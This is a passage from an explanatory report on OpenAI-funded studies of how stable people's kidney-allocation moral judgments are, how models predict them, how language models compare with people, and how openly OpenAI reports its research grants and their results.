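| Gains 5 years, no elderly dependants, 7 years waiting, can work 20 hours, normal weight | Gains 10 years, 2 elderly dependants, 3 years waiting, can work 30 hours, obese | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The first two pairs are the ones that the interviewers later put to all 20 participants, of whom 14 and 12 chose patient A.

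Stability was about 99% or higher for the obvious pairs in both experiments. In the first experiment, only one of the pairs meant to be divisive split people as much as intended, and its stability was 89.7%. On the four pairs that did divide people, participants went against their own usual choice about 10% to 14% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 people in the second experiment made the same choice every time on all six repeated pairs.

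These figures imply a limit on how accurate any forecast can be. A model that knew every participant's usual answer would still be wrong about 13% of the time on the three pairs in the table. The true limit on accuracy is probably a little lower, because the measure overstates the stability of people who waver. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% for stability on average, since whichever answer came up more often counts as the usual one.

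Participants don't seem to have changed their answers because they rushed. In the pair that split people most evenly, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either. One of the obvious pairs differed in all five features, and people's answers to it were still 99% stable.

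The best explanation is that some choices were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the scoring method described earlier, to each participant's answers. On the divisive pairs, people's answers were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this correlation may come from the method itself, because the researchers calculated the scores from all of a participant's answers, including the ones that changed.

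Someone who finds two patients equally deserving of a kidney can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without having changed their view. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but point out that the patients care who gets the kidney. They conclude that a model for such decisions should represent indecision as well as preference.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each day and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different days agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. Participants therefore seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with other participants.

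That comparison makes people look less consistent than they are. The researchers trained each one-day model on about 60 answers, but trained the models that compared one person with another on answers from all the sessions. Small samples alone cause some disagreement. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the one-day models still agreed on only about 88% of pairs, so real people were about eight percentage points less consistent than the simulated people.

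The participants were mostly in the United States and had nothing at stake. Of the 82 people recruited for the second experiment, only 29 gave all 600 answers, and those who drop out of a tedious study may differ from those who finish. But the result fits earlier research. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study, co-written by Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment on whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

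### When an algorithm picks the questions

Few doctors or managers would answer 600 questions to train a model of their moral views. Active learning reduces the number of questions by using an algorithm to choose each one based on the previous answers. If someone has already favoured a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old, a question about a 29-year-old and a 71-year-old would add little information, so it is more useful to present a pair whose outcome the algorithm can't yet predict.

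In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of active learning on simulated people, most of whom scored each option with a weighted sum of three to 15 features. One method chose the pair of options that the current model scored closest to a tie. The other, a Bayesian method, estimated the uncertainty about the person's preferences and chose the question likely to reduce it most. The researchers compared both with random questions, using 50 simulated people for each set-up, and measured accuracy on 1,000 new pairs.

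Both methods beat random questions as long as the simulated person's preferences stayed the same. The researchers then made the preferences change partway through. In one version, a person who had weighed five features began to use only the most important one after ten questions. The Bayesian method recovered and overtook random questioning within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the 50-question session, and sometimes did worse. They had been choosing questions based on answers that no longer applied.

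The harm from inconsistent answers depended on the kind of inconsistency. In one simulation, people had fixed weights but made random errors when they chose, which mattered most when the options were close. The Bayesian method kept its advantage even when these errors were large. In another simulation, the weights varied from question to question, as if a person cared more about waiting time in one case than in the next. Active learning then lost its advantage at almost every level of variation.

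The stability experiments don't settle which of these describes real people. Participants changed their answers more often when the choice was close, which fits the first pattern. But models fitted to a single day's answers differed from one another, which suggests that the weights shift too.

Active learning also helped less when the algorithm assumed a weighted sum but the simulated person used if-then rules, combined features in more complicated ways, or relied on facts the algorithm did not have. The interviews suggest that such mismatches are common. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that the most informative questions are about near-ties, which people answer least consistently.

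Keswani and colleagues suggest fixes, such as discarding a person's first few answers or giving more weight to recent ones. Most of these work only if the designer knows beforehand which problem to expect. All the results come from simulations with simple decision rules, so they show how active learning could fail with real people but not how often it would.

### Models that follow people's own rules

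If people use thresholds and shortcuts, a model could use them too. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built one that works in two steps. It first converts each feature into a contribution to the patient's score, using a rule learned from that person's answers. It then adds up the contributions and compares the two patients:

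P(A over B) = σ( Σ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)] )

aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, and hᵢ is the learned rule for that feature. The function σ turns the difference between the total scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In an ordinary weighted sum, hᵢ multiplies the value by a fixed weight, so its graph is a straight line. In the new model, hᵢ can also be a step function, for example 0 for no dependants and 1 for one or more. The rule for one feature can also depend on the value of another.

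Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few assumptions about how people choose. They assume that the order of the patients makes no difference, and that the probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities for A over B and B over C. If both are 0.7, the probability of choosing A over C is about 0.84 in the Bradley–Terry version. They also assume that the effect of changing two features together follows from the effect of changing each one alone, but relax this for features that alter the importance of others. Finally, they assume, as a technical condition, that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair of options.

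They tested the model on answers from 15 participants in the first stability experiment and 40 in the second, and on five simulated people who followed known rules. They trained a separate model for each real or simulated person on 70% of that person's answers, then used it to predict the rest. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions for the new model and some competing models.

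| Model | First experiment | Second experiment | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Bradley–Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |

In predicting real people's choices, the new model was at most one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression, a standard method that uses a weighted sum. Accuracy varied far more than that between participants. People may commonly use thresholds and shortcuts, but a weighted sum approximates them well enough to predict most choices.

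The new model's main advantage is that people can read it. For one participant, it showed that having one dependant counted about as much as having several, that past crimes hardly mattered, and that extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependants. Logistic regression was 76% accurate for this person, against 78% for the new model, but it did not capture the threshold for dependants or the link between dependants and years of life.

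The model's rules are readable, but they may not be the ones people used. The model recovered thresholds that the researchers had written into simulated people, such as giving a point to anyone who had waited more than six years. For real participants, the evidence is that the model fits their answers, but different ways of thinking can lead to the same answers. Asking participants whether they recognised their own reasoning in the rules would be a more direct test.

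The 90% accuracy is the strongest evidence here that the award's aim of predicting moral judgments is achievable. There may be little room for improvement, since participants in the second experiment gave their usual answer to the repeated pairs only 93% of the time. The comparison is rough because the researchers deliberately made half of those pairs easy.

However, overall accuracy is a weaker measure of performance on hard cases, and OpenAI funded research on choices in which morally relevant features conflict. If 70% of the pairs were clear and 30% were close, a model that got 97% of the clear pairs right but only 74% of the close ones would still score 90% overall. The models also need a lot of data from each person. For someone who gave 300 answers, the model trained on 210 of them.

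### From kidneys to a moral GPS

In her slides for the National Academies, Schaich Borg presents the moral GPS as a way for people and AI to improve each other's moral judgment. When users correct a model of their views, the model becomes more accurate, and they better understand what they believe and why. In one slide, a user thinks, "I didn't know I thought that!" She gives no results from people using the tool.

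The interviews give some support for the second benefit, because several people revised their views when they had to explain them. The stability experiments suggest a problem with the warnings the moral GPS would give when a decision departs from the user's model. People often went against their usual choice on close calls, even when they took longer to decide, so a warning might mean only that the user is torn. To recognize these cases, the tool would have to measure how firmly people hold each view, which requires repeating questions on different days.

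It is also uncertain how well the approach would work outside medicine. All the human choices in the group's papers described here concern kidneys. A kidney survey can reduce each patient to four or five numbers, but a judge deciding on bail or a manager reading a personnel file has to work out which facts matter before weighing them. Boerstler and colleagues caution that stability might be very different for other kinds of moral choice.

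Schaich Borg also says that technical tools alone cannot ensure the ethical use of AI, and she refers her audience to the group's book, *Moral AI: And How We Get There* (2024), for the other steps.

### Language models given the same patients

Instead of surveying people, a hospital could ask a chatbot which patient should get a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of nine language models with those of people in three earlier kidney studies, including the one by Boerstler and colleagues. The researchers work at Mozilla AI and Pennsylvania State University, and Dickerson had worked with the Duke team on the original kidney-exchange study. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may choose differently.

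When one patient was clearly the better choice, the models nearly always agreed with people. They often disagreed with the human majority on the divisive pairs that Boerstler and colleagues designed. For example, the models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity.

The researchers also tested the models on the eight patient profiles from the original kidney-exchange study. People had generally given age more weight than drinking, but many of the models did the opposite. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' health or drinking habits.

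The models were also much more uniform than people. Across 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for individual models in repeated runs. This compares many people with one model, and a single person might be just as uniform. Dickerson and colleagues reply that an organisation would typically put its questions to the same model repeatedly, so minority views would hardly ever appear in its answers. Even when the models could choose to flip a coin, they did so much less often than people did.

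The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, then tested the models on ten further choices from each person. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same choices reached 78%, so the language model's general knowledge gave it no advantage.

The training was less successful at teaching the models when to be undecided. They began to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. In a separate test, language models shown a few examples of one person's choices failed to reproduce that person's preferences.

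These results favour the Duke group's approach of learning from each person's own answers. However, the accuracy figures are not directly comparable with the 90% for individual models, because the participants judged different pairs of patients.

### Which results name OpenAI's money

| Work | Date | Funding acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues, simulations | July 2024 | OpenAI and Duke |
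| Boerstler and colleagues, stability | August 2024 | OpenAI and Duke |
| Keswani and colleagues, interviews | March 2025 | OpenAI and Duke, for three of the six authors |
| Cousins and colleagues, two-step model | September 2025 | OpenAI's support not established |
| Schaich Borg, slides | Undated | OpenAI, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and two Duke programmes |

Keswani, Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg, three of the interview study's six authors, thank OpenAI. All three were at Duke at the time. The other three worked at Carnegie Mellon, Oxford and Yale.

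None of the acknowledgements mentions "Making Moral AI", the title of the award. An acknowledgement this general wouldn't be enough to trace a paper to the agent call, but the Duke case is much clearer. Both investigators on the award co-wrote all three papers, which are about modelling moral judgments and came out while the award was running. No other OpenAI grant to the two investigators has come to light. The three papers can therefore count as outputs of the Duke award, though the acknowledgements don't show how much OpenAI paid or which parts of the work it funded.

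The two-step model has a weaker link to OpenAI's money. Cousins and colleagues used answers collected for the stability study, which OpenAI helped to fund, and both Duke investigators are among the authors. This connects the money to the data but doesn't establish that OpenAI paid for the new modelling. *Who Gets the Kidney?* uses some of the same data, but that doesn't make it an output of the award either.

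The book's funding is also unconfirmed. Schaich Borg recommends it in the slides that disclose OpenAI's support, but the disclosure refers to "this work" and does not mention the book. Members of the group have published other research since July 2022, including a 2024 chapter on whether patients' responsibility for their illness should affect who gets a kidney. The chapter's funding is unconfirmed too.

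## How openly the grants and their results were reported

Three papers acknowledge OpenAI's support for the Duke group's research, but readers of the press coverage could easily have missed them. Two of the papers appeared in summer 2024, yet that November TechCrunch wrote that little was public about the work, and ForkLog called details "scarce" in *OpenAI Backs Research into AI Morality*. The payment was listed in a tax return and the findings were in research papers, but no published list is known to have connected them.

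A grant can be open about some things and not others, so the table separates six things that a funder or recipient can publish. *Terms* are what the funder offered and how it chose recipients. *Conditions* are what recipients had to do in return, such as write a report. *Use* is what OpenAI did with the results.

"Not found" means that no such publication was found, though one may exist. "No" would require evidence that nobody published the information, such as a statement by OpenAI that it was withholding the names.

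| Did anyone publish... | Agent call | Duke award |
|---|---|---|
| the terms? | Yes | Not found |
| the recipients? | Not found | Yes |
| the amounts? | Only the range for each grant, $10,000 to $100,000 | Partly: $1 million announced, two payments of $333,333 in tax returns |
| the conditions? | Not found | Not found |
| the results? | Not found | Partly: three papers thank OpenAI |
| the use made of them? | Not found | Not found |

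OpenAI is not known to have refused to release anything, though Sinnott-Armstrong, at Duke, declined to discuss the project.

For its grants on governing AI agents, OpenAI published the information researchers needed to apply. The only sign of what happened after the deadline is Shavit's remark that the company had allocated grants.

Most of the public record of the Duke award comes from Duke's register, the researchers' acknowledgements and legally required tax returns. OpenAI volunteered little beyond a mention of Duke in its returns and a spokesperson's reference to a press release.

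It is also unclear whether Duke had to send OpenAI reports. Form 990 has a space where a charity describes how it monitors its grants to US organisations. OpenAI left that space blank in its 2023 return, although it described how it monitored grants abroad. In its 2024 return, OpenAI stated only in general terms that it "may" require reports.

### What OpenAI asked of other grant recipients

Requiring grantees to report to a funder doesn't necessarily inform the public, because the funder can keep the reports private. OpenAI's other programmes differ widely in whether reports become public.

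The programme with the fullest public record is one that OpenAI's nonprofit launched in May 2023, seven months before the call for proposals on governing AI agents. It paid ten teams to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October 2023 and release its code under an open-source licence. OpenAI promised that the results would be "freely accessible".

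OpenAI followed up with a public account, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), which summarises the work of all ten teams and includes some awkward findings. Most teams had serious trouble recruiting people with poor access to technology. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, which could skew the results. Many also found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. The Duke group reported the same problem in its own experiments later that year.

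OpenAI collected the teams' code and links to their reports in an online repository. It also posted a video of recipients presenting their projects and named the presenters on the video's page.

OpenAI also said it would set up a "Collective Alignment" team and run pilots that used the grant recipients' prototypes to steer its models. These plans don't show that any of the grants changed how ChatGPT behaves.

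OpenAI published the account on 16 January 2024, four days before applications for the agent grants closed, and thanked Shavit in it, among others. The company had therefore just shown that it could report publicly on a set of grants of up to about $100,000 when it chose its agent grantees.

The nonprofit's 2023 tax return is less complete than this account. In it, OpenAI named seven US organisations with grants of $100,000 to $110,000 that match the programme, but did not name foreign recipients. The return therefore leaves out the team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines.

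OpenAI required less of the winners of its Superalignment grants, a programme it announced at about the same time as the agent call. In its answers to applicants' questions, it asked for "a brief email every quarter" and expected recipients to "publish or otherwise make publicly available" their results at the end. The programme's page, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, does not list the winners, so readers have to rely on the tax return, which names 13 institutions, and on recipients' announcements.

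Those announcements can be more informative than a tax form. The University of Oxford named the professors in charge and the doctoral student whose ideas formed the core of the proposal, and said the team would study the internal reasoning of language models. It did not give the amount of the grant. OpenAI's 2024 tax return lists the exact amounts of 14 Superalignment grants but not the researchers or topics.

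A researcher who received $100,000 from the Superalignment programme had a stated duty to make the results public. No such duty is known for a grant of the same size from the agent call, though the contract may have included one.

The mental-health grants of December 2025 most closely resemble the agent call. OpenAI (2025) offered between $5,000 and $100,000 per project and up to $2 million in total. It listed research papers and datasets among the outputs it would welcome, but did not say that grantees had to publish them.

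In January 2026, OpenAI updated *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) to report that it had received more than 1,000 entries and had notified the applicants it would fund. In the update, it did not name these applicants or say how many there were. The grants came from OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company, rather than the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's tax return is unlikely to provide these details.

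OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) requires grantees to send OpenAI an interim update in early 2027 and a final report on the methods, results, limitations and any recommendations that the findings support. OpenAI "strongly" encourages researchers to publish, but "publication will not be a condition of receiving funding".

The announced terms don't forbid teams from publishing their findings, but a team could also report only to OpenAI. If a team found that teenagers who confide in a chatbot late at night see less of their friends, and told only OpenAI, the company would know something about its product that parents and regulators did not. Applications closed on 6 October 2026, and OpenAI plans to notify the winners by 13 November.

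OpenAI was much more open about a set of policy grants in August 2026. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) names all 14 projects and describes what most of them will produce. The Tax Foundation, for example, will write a white paper on how AI could change the sources of tax revenue. More than 400 people and organisations had responded to the call. The projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, but OpenAI did not say how much each one gets.

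The names of the think tank grant recipients were public, so other people could examine and comment on the selection, which is not possible for the agent grants. In *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, Chalfant (2026) pointed out that the US recipients came from across the political spectrum. One grant supports a joint project of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute.

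Another programme, the Economic Research Exchange, gives economists access to data on how people use OpenAI's products. OpenAI offers each project $25,000 for the lead researcher and $7,500 a month for an assistant, for a total of $40,000 over two months or $115,000 over a year (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers must share intermediate findings with OpenAI and produce at least one written output, which can be a memo.

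OpenAI published the terms of all six programmes. The table compares the rest.

| Programme | Recipients | Amounts | Duties of recipients | Results | Use by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic inputs, 2023 | All ten teams named | $100,000 each announced | Public report and open-source code | Summary, code and links to reports | Plans only |
| Superalignment, 2023 | 13 institutions in the tax return; others announced their own awards | 14 sums in the tax return | Quarterly email; public results | Left to recipients | None stated on the programme's page |
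| Mental health, 2025 | None named on the programme's page | Range and maximum total | Outputs expected; no stated duty to publish | None on the programme's page | Meant to inform its safety work |
| Teen development, 2026 | Not yet chosen | Up to $1 million each, $5 million in total | Interim update and final report to OpenAI | Not yet due | Meant to inform products for teenagers |
| Policy projects, 2026 | All 14 named | Total only | Planned outputs described for most projects | Due in 2027 | None stated |
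| Economic Research Exchange, 2026 | No promise in the call to name them | Fixed rates | Interim findings, a written output and OpenAI's review before publication | No promise in the call to publish them all | Meant to inform its own research |

OpenAI's openness about its grants has varied by programme, with no steady trend over time. It disclosed most about the democratic-inputs and policy grants, which it presented as ways to involve outsiders in public decisions. It asked for more private reporting where the research could affect its products or draw on its data. The agent call was also meant to influence products, so its sparse public record fits this pattern, but six programmes are too few to show that the link to products was the reason.

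OpenAI directs visitors to its grants portal to its "active grant programs" and provides no archive of past awards or results there. It still shows the original terms on the page for the agent call, and has added only that the programme has closed.

### Review before publication and the right to block it

The Economic Research Exchange requires researchers to "coordinate external communication or publication through the agreed OpenAI review path", wording that could be read in two very different ways.

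An economist might find that firms hire fewer junior staff after they start using ChatGPT. If OpenAI has only a right to review her paper, it can check that no customer is identifiable and point out mistakes, but she can publish even if it dislikes the conclusion. She needs OpenAI's consent if it has a right to block publication.

It is unclear from the published terms which of these applies. OpenAI writes that researchers "will retain independence in study design and analysis", but does not promise them independence in publication. It says the review is for "accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context". Privacy and legal checks are hard to object to when researchers work with confidential data about users. "Appropriate context" is much vaguer, and a company could use it to ask for a softer conclusion.

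OpenAI also asks applicants to describe their expected contributions to "approved public communication". The word "approved" suggests that OpenAI might have to agree to publication, but it does not explicitly give OpenAI a veto. OpenAI calls all the terms preliminary, and a signed agreement would replace them. A clause letting researchers publish after a fixed period, such as 30 days, would give OpenAI time for its checks and remove most of the doubt about whether it could block publication.

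Even without a veto, OpenAI could delay a paper by reviewing it slowly, because the researchers get the data under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI decides what they may reveal. Nothing in the terms shows that it intends to do this.

Neither the agent call nor the Duke award is known to have a clause letting OpenAI review papers before publication. The three Duke papers are mostly about what makes moral judgments hard to predict, which is not the topic a funder of models that predict them would most want covered. If OpenAI had a right to block papers, it did not use it on these three. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI blocked others, since those would not have been published.

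### Reasons to ask little of recipients

The usual argument for light reporting is that small grants can't support much paperwork. The smallest agent grant was $10,000, and the shortest project lasted three months. Spending one week of that project on reports would take up about 8% of the time, and independent researchers have no university office to help them. A quick, simple grant may also attract people who would never apply for a government one.

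This is a good argument against long reports, but a weak one against publishing a list of winners, because the funder would compile the list. OpenAI described each of the 14 policy projects, though they received only about $71,000 each on average, well within the range offered in the agent call. Funders can publish long lists too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits* reports that the charity announced 208 recipients from one fund. The UK government's AI Security Institute listed the first 60 winners of its grants for AI alignment research, chosen from more than 800 applications.

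Academic freedom is a more serious concern. A funder that reads interim findings may start suggesting what to study next, and researchers who hope for another grant may follow those suggestions. On this view, scholars should decide what to publish and when. OpenAI respects that freedom by leaving publication to the researchers.

Yet the teen researchers still have to report to OpenAI, so the funder could pressure them, and the public may get nothing in return. A duty to publish whatever the study finds can protect researchers, because they can point to it if a funder hints that a result should stay private. The Superalignment terms came close to this, since OpenAI expected public results but let the researchers choose the form.

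Privacy is another reason for a funder to limit what it reports. Applications may contain unpublished ideas, and few applicants want their rejections made public. In its *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), OpenAI promised that only authorised staff would see the proposals.

But naming the winners reveals nothing about the applicants OpenAI turned down. Under the cybersecurity terms, applicants consented by taking part to OpenAI publishing their name, project title, website and a brief description. The company could easily have included such a clause in the contracts for the agent grants, and may have done so.

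A few recipients might have good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone whose research draws on their own mental illness. OpenAI could publish the topic and amount of such a grant without the name, much as charities do for individuals on Form 990.

### Reasons to publish more

OpenAI pays for research into the risks of products it sells. Readers need to know this to judge the research, though it doesn't make the research wrong. OpenAI recognises the problem in the teen call, where it asks applicants to disclose conflicts of interest and says it will judge whether a project can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable to providers of AI products". It will also consider how well a project complements its own research agenda, and may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT.

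Funding acknowledgements appear only in published work, so readers can't use them to find projects that were never published. Suppose OpenAI paid ten teams to study whether asking users for approval stops agents from making bad purchases. Four teams find that it helps and publish their results, while six find no effect and move on without publishing. A reader would see only the four successes, but with a list of all ten projects, they would know that six were missing and could ask about them. The best argument against such a list is that researchers already disclose their funders, as the Duke group did, and that a list might lead people to dismiss good work because of who paid for it.

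The six missing studies would also be useful to other teams, who could avoid repeating them. OpenAI's democratic-inputs summary shows what people can learn from difficulties. It describes sessions in which a small group believed strongly that AI assistants should never refuse certain questions, and majority voting produced outcomes that this group strongly disliked. Knowing this would help someone design a similar process.

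A failed project doesn't need a full paper. Many projects fail for dull reasons, such as a researcher changing jobs or too few people answering a survey. Nobody would learn much from a full paper about such a project, and writing it might take longer than the study did. One page on what the team tried and why it stopped would be enough, and would take far less work than a second team's attempt at the same project.

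Of the arguments for open reporting, public accountability depends most on who paid for the grants. Donors to a US charity can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and the charity pays little or no tax, so the public has a stake in how it spends its money. OpenAI's nonprofit can answer that it files the returns the law requires, and that they name US organisations and the amounts they received. In some other areas, it discloses little beyond what the law requires. Asked on its 2024 return about public access to its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements, it wrote, "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

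One of the commercial companies probably paid the agent grants, and companies don't usually have to disclose which researchers they support. They would have less reason to fund researchers if every small grant brought new obligations.

In its 2023 tax return, OpenAI's charity counted grants and credits from the for-profit entities among the milestones it had reached "through its control" of those entities. This weakens its case for treating the recipients as a private business matter.
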